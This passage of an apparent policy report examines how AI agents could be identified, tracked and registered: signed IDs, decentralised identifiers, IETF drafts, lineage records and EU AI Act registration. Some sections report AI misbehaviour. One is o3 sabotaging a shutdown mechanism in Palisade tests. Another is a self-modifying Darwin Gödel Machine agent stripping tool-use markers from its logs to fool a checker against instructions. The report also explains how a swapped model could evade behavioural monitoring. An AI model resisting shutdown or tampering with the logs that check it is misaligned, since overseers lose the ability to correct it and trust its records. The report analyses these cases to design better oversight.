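If only the ID is signed, the fraudster can copy it onto a different claim and the signature will still be genuine. The hosting company therefore has to hash the text of the claim, join the hash to the ID and sign both, so that the hash won't match if the ID is attached to another claim. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about origin to images and other content, as an existing way to do this. The signed data should also include the recipient and the time,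 or the fraudster could send the whole package again somewhere else.

These defences protect the ID, but the information in it may still be wrong. By April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the first release, so a valid ID would have linked to an outdated description.

### When an agent needs a new ID

Deployers also have to decide when one instance ends and another begins. The table applies the paper's rules to the repair chain's agent.

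| Event | What the hosting company does |
|---|---|
| A new customer starts a chat | Issues a new ID |
| The customer returns the next day and reloads the saved chat | Keeps the old ID, because earlier incidents and instructions still matter |
| The customer asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both | Gives each branch its own ID, linked to the original |
| The hosting company's software combines the agent with another that estimates repair costs | Gives the composite a new ID linked to both agents, which keep their own IDs because they can go on running separately |
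| The repair chain fine-tunes Alder-8B through the hosting company's service | Changes the system part of the identifier and links it to the original system |

The system part also changes if the deployer puts a different model behind the same product. This rule is stricter than DeepSeek's practice of moving a name from one model to the next. It is also stricter than the European Commission's compute threshold, since even a tiny fine-tune gets a new system identifier.

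The rules work only for events the deployer can see. An employee of the repair chain could paste an old conversation into a new chat, and the new instance would get a fresh ID with no ancestor. The hosting company could search for similar text in each customer's chats, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. The chain could also feed the answers of two hosted agents into its own program. The hosting company would then see two ordinary agents but not the combined system that filed the claim.

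A larger problem arises when people run models themselves. If the chain went back to running claims-mini on its own server, it would have to issue its own IDs, and it could give its agent a new ID with a clean record after every complaint. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites, but leave the details to later work. Let's Encrypt can check that an applicant controls a web address. A similar service for agents could check that an applicant controls a key, but it would have no obvious way to find out which model the applicant was running.

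### Identifiers based on keys

Ramil and colleagues designed their scheme for agents that have no common deployer or registrar. It uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which anyone can create from a public key, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder of a DID. For the repair chain it would work as follows:

1. The agent's software generates a private key and a public key, and derives a DID from the public key.
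2. The chain records the DID, the public key and the hash of claims-mini on a blockchain.
3. The chain signs a credential that allows this DID to file claims of up to $5,000 for the next 30 days.
4. The company receiving a claim sends the agent a random challenge, which the agent's software signs with the private key.
5. The company checks the signature, the limits in the credential and whether the chain has cancelled it.

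A successful check shows that the sender controls the private key and has the chain's permission, but not that there is only one sender. If the chain copied the agent and its key to ten servers, all ten copies would pass as the same agent. One person can also create thousands of DIDs, and the scheme relies on blockchain fees to make this expensive.

A DID's owner may also be just another DID. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that if a pseudonymous owner's agent causes a loss, their system can prove which owner is liable but can't make that owner pay more than the money locked up in advance.

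A verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) would fill part of this gap. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies and other organisations, which banks and regulators use to identify the parties to a transaction. The vLEI is a signed digital version of the code. GLEIF authorises issuers, which check an organisation and its representatives. The organisation can then vouch for people acting on its behalf.

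The repair chain could use its vLEI to sign the agent's permission to file claims. The recipient could then follow the signatures from the agent's key to the repair chain, then to the issuer and finally to GLEIF. The signatures identify a legal entity that a court can reach, but they give no information about the model. A vLEI would also be little use to a hobbyist running claims-mini at home, because the codes are for organisations and people in business.

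AI authors of scientific papers present a different problem, because the name on a paper may stay the same for years. In the Project Rachel experiment, an AI author published more than a dozen papers and was invited to review someone else's. Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose a permanent identifier for such authors in *AICID* and have built a prototype. Each identifier must link to the ORCID, the standard researcher identifier, of at least one human researcher. A public record lists the operator, the date of creation, and the name and version of the underlying model.

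Vidal and Monperrus let the operator decide whether a new model counts as a new author. One operator might register a new identifier for each major model release, while another might keep the same one because the release hardly changed how the system works. This is reasonable for collecting an author's publications in one place. But the proposal doesn't require a dated history of model versions, so a reader who looked up a three-year-old paper might see only the current model. It also doesn't require the author to sign papers with a key, which would help detect someone else using the identifier.

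### Work on internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the protocols computers use to communicate over the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, so a draft is not an IETF position. Employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta wrote one of the most developed drafts on agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It defines an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, that repeatedly calls a language model and tools. The minutes of a June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), summarise the reasoning as "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch."

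Each program gets one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. The draft forbids giving the language model access to the credential, because an attacker could manipulate the model into outputting it. This is good security practice, but it means the identifier refers to the program rather than the model. The repair chain's program would keep the same identifier whether it called Alder-8B or claims-mini.

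When an agent acts for somebody, its access token names both the agent and that person. Kasselman and colleagues also require tamper-evident logs that record at least the agent, the person, the requested action, the decision to allow it and the time, along with some other details. They don't require the logs to record the model or its version, so an investigator could trace the false collision claim to the chain's program and the customer but might still not know which model had written it. A working group on workload identity (WIMSE) has adopted the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and continues it under a new name, according to the draft's IETF status page.

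Many agents can also share one identifier. McGuinness (2026) points out that an agent platform typically registers once and then runs a separate agent for every session or task, so the services those agents use receive only the platform's identifier. His draft adds an identifier for each instance, and a party called an attester provides statements about the instance's platform, model and runtime environment. The draft also has rules for agents that start sub-agents. Of the IETF drafts described here, it is closest to the instance IDs of Chan and colleagues.

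Working across companies is harder still. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes an agent from one organisation calling a tool at another. The second organisation has to judge permissions that the first issued, usually without any agreement between them. The draft calls for every step in a chain of agents to be able to reduce those permissions but never extend them, and for outsiders to be able to verify this.

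These problems came up again at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that one session discussed how existing standards had often blurred the difference between software and a running copy of it. The meeting also held a session called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had proposed a session on the subject in May, but the IETF declined that request in July.

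The draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To make it possible to find out which agent went wrong, the draft proposes that each participant record its own part under a shared trace number. The records would include the user's request, each transfer of authority, each change in permissions and each action. An investigator could put them in order and see where the request for a cheap flight was lost. This fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the participants collude.

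The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards for DIDs and verifiable credentials. The minutes of its *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) describe a demonstration of MCPI, a framework for agent identity and delegation. They also mention that the group had banned agents from its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to a person.

### A valid credential with a different model behind it

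| Design | What the identifier refers to | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One instance | The deployer should change the system part |
| Ramil and colleagues | Whoever holds the key | The DID stays valid, though changed behaviour may raise an alarm |
| vLEI | An organisation | Nothing |
| Vidal and Monperrus | An AI author, as its operator defines it | The operator chooses whether to register a new author |
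| Kasselman and colleagues | The program that calls the model | The identifier can stay the same |
| McGuinness | One instance, with a statement about its model | The statement should change, if the attester notices |

Suppose the repair chain registers a DID with the hash of claims-mini and then quietly switches to a cheaper model. The private key hasn't changed, so the agent still signs every challenge correctly. The chain's permission is still in force, and the blockchain still contains the hash of claims-mini. Every check succeeds, although the agent no longer runs claims-mini.

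Ramil and colleagues recognise this problem and try to detect the switch from the agent's behaviour. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm when the response time differs from the norm by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A replacement model that took 280 milliseconds would trigger the alarm, but one that took 230 would not.

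The paper proves that its system detects any switch that pushes at least one monitored measurement past its limit. This is nearly true by definition, and the paper admits that it's unclear how many real switches would do so. A slow network could cause a false alarm, while a model chosen to match the old one's speed and refusal rate could escape notice. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would help. But the recorded hash can't be used to check a live agent, because the owner doesn't reveal the weights again after registration.

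Connecting the credential to the model requires evidence about the model at the time it is used. If the chain runs the model itself, trusted hardware can report the hash of the loaded weights, and the issuer can issue a credential only if the hash matches. The same hardware can protect the agent's private key so that only the approved software can use it. Kasselman and colleagues allow such checks whenever an agent gets or renews a credential, but don't require them or say how often to repeat them. If a credential lasted an hour and nothing prevented the software from loading other weights, the chain could switch models just after a renewal and run the new one for nearly an hour before the next check.

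A rented model needs a further step, because the chain's hardware can provide evidence only about the chain's own program. The hosting company would have to sign a statement covering the model's hash, the request and the answer. The agent would send this statement with the claim, and the recipient could check that the claim matched the answer. Kühlewind and Birkholz's record of an action could hold this evidence, since it can include proof of what was running, and in what configuration, when the action took place, or a note that no proof exists. The evidence is optional in their design, but the recipient of an insurance claim or a request for a large payment would have good reason to require it.

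### Privacy

An identifier that helps an investigator follow an agent can also help others follow its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would learn much less from an ordinary search. If several services could recognise the same agent, they could combine what each knew about its user. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which let advertisers track people from one website to another.

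The usual reply is selective disclosure, which means showing each recipient only the facts it needs. Ramil and colleagues describe an agent that gives an auditor its DID and its owner's DID but withholds its model and performance. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, with which an agent could show that it meets a performance standard without revealing the measurements. Published measurements of a trading agent's behaviour might help competitors work out its strategy.

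But hiding these details doesn't prevent tracking, because every set of facts the agent discloses in this scheme includes its DID. The paper's example agent uses the same DID for financial trading and for managing shipments, so two services could track it by comparing their lists of DIDs. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service. They would encrypt the shared trace number where an investigator needs to follow a chain of agents, so that only chosen auditors can read it. Even a public log that contains only a hash of a conversation would still reveal that an interaction took place at a certain time.

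The drawback of separate identifiers is that services can't tell when the same agent is causing trouble for several of them. The deployer can still combine their complaints if it keeps a list of which identifiers belong to which agent. But someone could steal that list, and Chan and colleagues worry that governments could demand it.

For the repair chain, this is probably an acceptable compromise. The company receiving a claim needs to know which business is responsible and needs an identifier to quote in a complaint, while the hosting company can keep the rest for a court to request. Many everyday tasks need less because, as Flanagan points out, a service can check that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who granted that permission. But people may not get to choose whether their agents carry IDs. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents with IDs come to deal mainly with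 one another, anyone whose agent lacks one could be at a severe disadvantage.

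## What counts as one AI when agents copy, merge and modify themselves?

Anyone who issues an ID to an agent has to decide where that agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates why this is hard with a story set in 2030.

A homeowner accepts an offer from a Claude agent to speed up their internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults a service built on GPT-7. A group of small Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points, while the homeowner's Alexa coordinates with the others. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, because at least one AI got in with default passwords. The Qwen agents, which had consulted a network-mapping service called MeshBoost, no longer exist. An agent identifying itself as "Claude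 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, and nobody admits to running it.

Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The story doesn't give every number, so suppose there were five Qwen agents, one GPT-7 instance and one MeshBoost agent. Suppose also that the homeowner's 18 Claudes worked in one shared conversation and had the same weights as the unclaimed Claude.

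| Unit | Number in the story | What the count is useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | 5 | Recalling a model that tends to try default passwords | Treats every other household's Claude as the same AI |
| Instance | 27 | Finding the session that approved the route | Most instances end long before anyone investigates |
| Conversation | 10 | Finding out what information the instances shared | Copying or combining transcripts changes the count |
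| Group with a shared goal | 2 or 3 | Deciding which agents a penalty would influence | Nobody can observe the goals directly |

The five sets of weights are Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and the models behind Alexa and MeshBoost. The groups are the homeowner's agents and MeshBoost's agents. The unclaimed Claude may belong to either group or to someone else.

Arbel and colleagues want to count AIs by their goals. They draw on the philosopher John Locke's idea that mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way. The 18 Claudes would be one agent if their beliefs and aims worked together to produce what they did. But they concede that such groups of beliefs and aims are very hard to identify in a swarm, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

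### Thin and thick identity

*Thin identity* connects an AI's action to a human principal, much as banking rules connect a payment to a known customer. The unclaimed Claude in the story lacks this connection and could have been working for the homeowner, MeshBoost or a criminal.

*Thick identity* distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will have to penalise AI agents directly, for instance by confiscating money they manage, and will need thick identity to do so. They compare holding only humans liable to a legal system in which courts could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee. The employee knows the plan and can easily abandon it, whereas Walmart would have to watch all its staff all the time to prevent the killings.

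A penalty deters only if it affects whoever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. Suppose instead that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. Only punishing both would deter them, so the law must treat them as one agent.

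A Brazilian court faced a similar problem with identical twins in a paternity case. A DNA test could not show which twin was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

The right penalty for the 18 Claudes depends on their goals in the same way. If each cares only about its own task, a fine split equally among them would cost the offender an eighteenth of it. If they all share one goal, deleting the offender would leave 17 others to pursue that goal.

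There is a little evidence about how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a sentence saying that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models act as though the survival of a copy matters to them. But that sentence also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which alone could have changed the results.

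### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the counting problem with a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*. It would work as follows:

1. A person sets up the A-corp and discloses that they own it. A public registry lists the company, its owner and its public keys.
2. The A-corp gets a unique identifier. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
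3. The owner gives a managing AI the company's private key. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a valid certificate, which means a signature made with this key or with a token derived from it.
4. The manager issues limited tokens to other AIs. One copy of Claude might be able to read the network settings, while another could spend up to $100.
5. The law eventually requires agents to use an A-corp for economically significant actions, and requires businesses to check their certificates.
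6. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, so the manager gives wide powers only to AIs that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and close.

If this worked, nobody outside an A-corp would need to know how many AIs it contained. The law would treat it as one agent and, after enough competition, it would behave like one too.

The ownership record is the most convincing part. Like the signed company codes that banks could use for agents, it leads to somebody who can be taken to court. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than their stake. If an A-corp with $5,000 caused $200,000 of damage, the victim might recover only $5,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable for fraud or for giving a company too little capital, and that lawmakers could remove the limit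 if experience showed a need. An owner could also put the company in the name of someone with no money.

The certificate works well for purchases and contracts, because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. It is much less useful after a break-in like the contractor's, where the network accepted a default password and didn't require a certificate, so an A-corp's records might contain no entry for the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues would penalise people who use unregistered agents and businesses that fail to check. These penalties would make it harder for such agents to buy computing power, but wouldn't help an investigator who had only the router's logs.

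The claim about resources is plausible for an agent that runs a warehouse for years and pays for its own computing. The agents in the story finished in twenty minutes, and the FBI arrived three months later. A fine could influence them only if they had acted with the A-corp's future in mind. A small model such as claims-mini can also run on a laptop whose owner pays for the electricity.

In the paper's example of a manager sharing power, one Claude is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it can let the Copenhagen agent compare the prices of cars to the airport, and give that agent more powers only after finding reason to trust it. This depends on the manager judging other AIs' goals correctly, and Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs may not know even their own goals.

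They therefore rely on competition to eliminate badly organised A-corps. But human companies can survive for years with quarrelling managers if they have a profitable product. Competition would also reward A-corps that caused harm without getting caught. An owner could keep a failing A-corp going by putting in more money, or empty a successful one by paying out its assets as dividends, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

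A group of AIs with a single goal might run two A-corps, keeping its money in one and taking its risks through the other. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and observe that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries. But they also mention people who hide behind "subsidiaries of subsidiaries", and the group would need only two companies to shield its money this way.

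No A-corps exist, so there is no direct evidence about how they would behave. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation may show that models react to incentives, but not that groups of them would organise themselves into coherent units.

### Is human liability enough?

Arbel and colleagues describe several legal scholars who think the law should deal only with the people and companies behind an AI. Jack Balkin thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them. Maarten Herbosch points out that current agents must constantly consult humans, which weakens the case for making them legal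 persons. Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects criminals to benefit most.

Herbosch's point is weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An owner who has to pay for every harm has a reason to choose a safer model or run fewer agents, even if they could not have foreseen the particular accident. Arbel and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that making an owner pay for harm they could not practically have prevented deters nothing.

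Developers can also retrain a model, which no employer can do to an employee. After the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the useful responses were to change the test, the instructions or the model, and Anthropic could do all three. Confiscating money from the instance that wrote the tip would have achieved nothing. Thin identity seems sufficient for agents like this one. The case for thick identity is stronger for agents that manage their own money for long periods with little supervision.

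Arbel and colleagues answer three other objections, but none of their answers deals with the unsigned break-in. The first objection is that they treat AIs as people. They reply that an agent only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal and doesn't need to feel fear or desire. The second is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough wealth to turn on people. They reply that an A-corp's assets would at least be visible, and that courts could seize them. The third is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy, in which case Arbel and colleagues suggest taxing them.

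### Three ways an agent can change itself

Even an agent that never copies itself may not stay the same. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI whose weights, instructions and history change over time to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces it plank by plank. Some agents now make such changes to themselves. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" broadly enough to include changes to an agent's weights, its behaviour while running and the software around it.

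An agent can change itself most easily by editing its memory or instructions. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own prompts, notes and stored skills after each task. These changes take little compute and take effect immediately, and the weights stay the same.

An agent can also rewrite its own software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple programming agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent studied its test results, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The researchers' system tested each new version and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. The system then picked another version from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

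After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a programming test, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Claude's weights never changed, so their hash stayed the same even though the agent had become much more capable.

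The improvements also held when the model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting software scored 19 per cent and the evolved software 59.5 per cent. Much of what distinguished this agent was therefore in its software, which a register of models would not record. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another programming agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its tools while working on a task, so even one run may involve several versions.

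*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that can also edit the part of its program that decides what to change. Its score for predicting which research papers conferences would accept rose from 0 to 0.710, although it started at zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format. Its score for designing training rewards for robots rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The researchers then moved parts of these agents into a system for grading mathematics. Transferring only the part that makes modifications led to a gain of 0.620 after 50 rounds, compared with 0.100 for the part that performs the tasks. When an agent is assembled from two others, most of its later development may therefore come from one of them.

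The third route is to change the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications and then trains on that list. The researchers reward the model for lists that improve its later answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 47 per cent of questions correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. On a small, selected set of visual puzzles, where the model chose its own training settings, the success rate was 72.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the reward stage. But the model's performance on earlier passages gradually fell as it made more edits.

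A model can now change its weights without a training run. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights responsible. The edits raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. Such a change would barely count under a rule based on training compute, like the European Commission's.

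Agents can also train other models. In *PostTrainBench* (March 2026), the best agent brought small models to an average score of 23.2 per cent, while their developers' own versions averaged 51.1 per cent. The agent stays the same but produces a derived model, and the person who ordered the work may not have chosen the training data.

| Identifier | After a change to memory or instructions | After a change to the software | After a change to the weights |
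|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Same | Same | Different |
| Hash of the whole system | Different, if it covers memory | Different | Different |
| Fingerprint in the weights | Still matches | Still matches | Probably matches after small edits |
| Fingerprint in the answers | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Attestation report | Same, unless it covers memory | Different, if it covers that software | Different at the next check |
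| Private key or company identifier | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |

The entries for fingerprints are partly guesswork, because the tests described earlier used models modified by people rather than by agents. Hash matches can also be misleading, because SEAL stores each update in a small add-on to the original weights. An investigator who hashed only the main file could find a match and miss the change.

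Keys and company identifiers survive all three kinds of change but, as with a swapped model, reveal nothing about them.

### Identity as a record of changes

Another approach is to stop looking for a trait that lasts. An AI would count as the same one if an unbroken, signed record connected its present state to a registered starting point, however much it had changed on the way. Suppose the repair chain lets its agent modify itself. The record might begin like this:

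| Entry | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | The chain installs claims-mini with its instructions and tools |
| 2 | The agent adds a note to its memory that complete claims get paid faster |
| 3 | The agent rewrites its form-filling tool to reject blank fields |
| 4 | The agent edits its weights overnight |

Each entry would work like a signed lineage record, but it would cover the whole system instead of only the model file:

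entry hash = hash(previous entry hash, system hash, description, time)

If someone altered entry 2, its hash would change, and entry 3 would no longer match it. To hide the change, the forger would have to rewrite and re-sign every later entry, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would still notice.

If the agent filed the false collision claim between entries 3 and 4, the investigator would have a promising lead, because the form had just stopped accepting blanks and the agent may have invented an accident to complete it. The weights had not changed since installation, so a hash of them could not have revealed this possible cause.

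The record also means that no one has to choose a single count when an agent is copied. If the chain copies the agent to ten branches after entry 4, the record splits into ten, all with the same first four entries. A recall to correct entry 3 would cover all ten agents, while a complaint about something one agent did later would concern only that one. When two agents merge, the new entry lists both parents. The record for the homeowner's 18 Claudes would be one line that splits into 18, and the investigator could follow whichever part mattered.

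The Darwin Gödel Machine already keeps something close to this. Its archive links each version to its parent and stores the code changes, so a researcher can trace the best agent back to the first. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents whose weight changes are explicit edits that people can read, test and reverse. A record could include these edits in full. For ordinary training, the record would need the training data or a copy of the new weights, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't recreate it. Saving all 4 gigabytes of claims-mini every night would take about 1.5 terabytes a year.

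An unbroken record does not show that an agent still behaves as it did. SEAL gradually loses earlier knowledge, but this would not break the record, so an auditor would still have to decide when a certificate had expired, as regulators do with new versions. The frequency of entries also matters, because an agent may write to its memory hundreds of times a day, and a single daily entry would not show its exact state at the moment of an incident.

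### When the agent keeps its own record

A self-modifying agent may be able to change the software that writes the record, as happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude sometimes produced text that looked like tool output when it had not used the tool, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this.

The agent's software added markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. A separate checker looked for these markers in Claude's own text, where they would show that Claude was imitating a tool. One version of the agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the fake tool use continued without the checker detecting it. Another version reached 1.67 without cheating.

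This was one case in an experiment with three programming tasks, and the agent was working towards a score rather than hiding a crime. But a signed chain of entries would not have prevented it, because the agent's software would also have signed a log without markers, and every signature would have been valid.

We know about the change because the agent did not control the archive, which preserved the edit line by line. *Hyperagents* kept the same separation. Its agents built their own memory and performance tracker, but in the main experiments they could not alter how the researchers' system selected and tested them. The researchers logged every code change and published the logs. They also report early experiments in which agents could modify part of the selection process, so the separation is a design choice that later systems may drop.

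For the repair chain, the recorder should therefore run outside the agent, with a signing key that the agent can't use. It should hash the system before each start and block any version without an entry. It should apply the same checks to changes made while the agent is running, or the agent could edit its weights in memory and restore them before the next check.

The chain could still tamper with a recorder it owned. Sending each new hash to an outside party would stop the chain from rewriting old entries, but not from running an unrecorded copy on another machine. If that copy filed a claim, the insurer could ask it for the latest entry in its record and treat it as unidentified if it had none.

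## What do today's registers of AI systems record?

Public registers of AI systems mostly record product names and the companies or people responsible for them. They contain little to show which weights an agent was running on a given day. The European Union has written detailed rules for a register but hasn't opened it. China has collected filings for years, Estonia is planning a code for agents, and the United States has no general public register. Sites that host models for download hold far more entries than any government list. They also have a field for a model's parent, but uploaders can leave it blank.

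### The EU database

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, the duty covers systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Public authorities must also register their own use of a listed system, but private companies that only use one don't have to.

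Suppose the repair chain builds a tool called ChainHire from claims-mini and uses it to rank applicants for mechanics' jobs. It would be the provider of a high-risk system. The marked-up Act from Osborne Clarke contains the list of information the chain would have to submit, most of which appears here:

| Information required | What the chain might enter |
|---|---|
| Provider's name, address and contact details | The repair chain's own |
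| Trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable | ChainHire, product 0017 |
| Intended purpose, components and functions | Ranking applicants for mechanics' jobs |
| Data used and operating logic | A language model compares each application with the job description |
| Status | In service |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if there is one | None |
| EU countries where the system is available | Germany and Austria |
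| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Two attached documents |

This entry would lead a rejected applicant to the company responsible. It would not show that ChainHire runs on claims-mini, or that claims-mini descends from Alder-8B, because the form has no field for the underlying model, its version or its hash. The chain could volunteer a hash as the additional reference, but "product 0017" would probably satisfy the wording too, and the chain could keep that number after replacing the model.

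Providers must keep their entries up to date, but they don't have to include a history of changes. If the chain replaced claims-mini in March, an applicant rejected in February might find either an unchanged entry or one that described only the new system.

The missing information should be in the provider's technical documentation, which the Act requires to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. Authorities can ask for that documentation, but it isn't part of the public entry.

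A certificate from an outside assessor could also help, since it must include the data needed to identify the system. But the Act requires outside assessment only for some biometric systems. Providers of recruitment tools check their own compliance, so ChainHire would have no certificate to upload.

### Exempt systems and hidden entries

Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only a minor task. If the chain's tool only copied applicants' details into a standard layout, the chain might decide that the tool was exempt, but it would still have to register it.

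The Commission tried to abolish this requirement in the 2026 amendments, but the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that its proposal did not become law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

The same regulation shortened the form for exempt systems, so providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they offer it. The public will therefore see which exemption the chain relied on but not its reasons, although a national authority can request the full assessment. Without the list of countries, an authority recalling a faulty system could not tell from the entry which other authorities to warn.

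Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so a person wrongly flagged at a border could not look up the system responsible. These entries also leave out the system's operating logic and any certificate. Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

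The Act requires a unique number only for trials. A provider that tests a listed system in real-world conditions before release must register the test under a "Union-wide unique single identification number". Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, only authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public. The number identifies the trial rather than the system, so it doesn't have to appear in the system's later entry.

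This database lists systems, so it has no entries for general-purpose models. The Act separately requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but that list would probably not include a model as small as Alder-8B. One entry could cover many releases, because the Commission treats everything a company develops from the same large training run as one model. The Commission adds that working out whether a release with a new name is a new model may require unpublished technical details. An outsider could therefore have trouble matching the product they used to an entry.

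Most AI systems will never appear in either place. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the Act, that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. The agent that filed the false collision claim would probably be missing too.

### When registration starts

Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would not establish the EU's database of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* website is already online, and its welcome text describes it as the official database and states that providers must register. But the site is labelled "POC", which usually stands for proof of concept.

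The duty to register may already have begun. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and the duty to register is in Section 5. Read literally, the Act has required providers to register since August in a database that isn't ready. Henning noticed the same gap and thought companies might still have to meet the August date.

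The more sensible reading of the law is that registration starts in December 2027. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system has that status under the Act, so there is arguably nothing to register. The same reasoning applies to exempt systems, because the exemption is also in Article 6. The Commission's answers to common questions support this reading, since they give December 2027 as the start of the obligations for listed systems and include registration among a provider's obligations. The August 2028 date shouldn't affect the database, because Article 49 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are in regulated products.

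Systems already in use may stay out of the database for years. The amended Act applies to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the high-risk chapter takes effect. If the repair chain launched ChainHire in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the chain might never have to register it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

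The cut-off is unclear because the Act refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and different sections of that chapter apply from different dates. The Commission's answers still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems. A company that launched a recruitment tool in October 2026 could therefore reach different conclusions from the two texts.

### China's filing numbers

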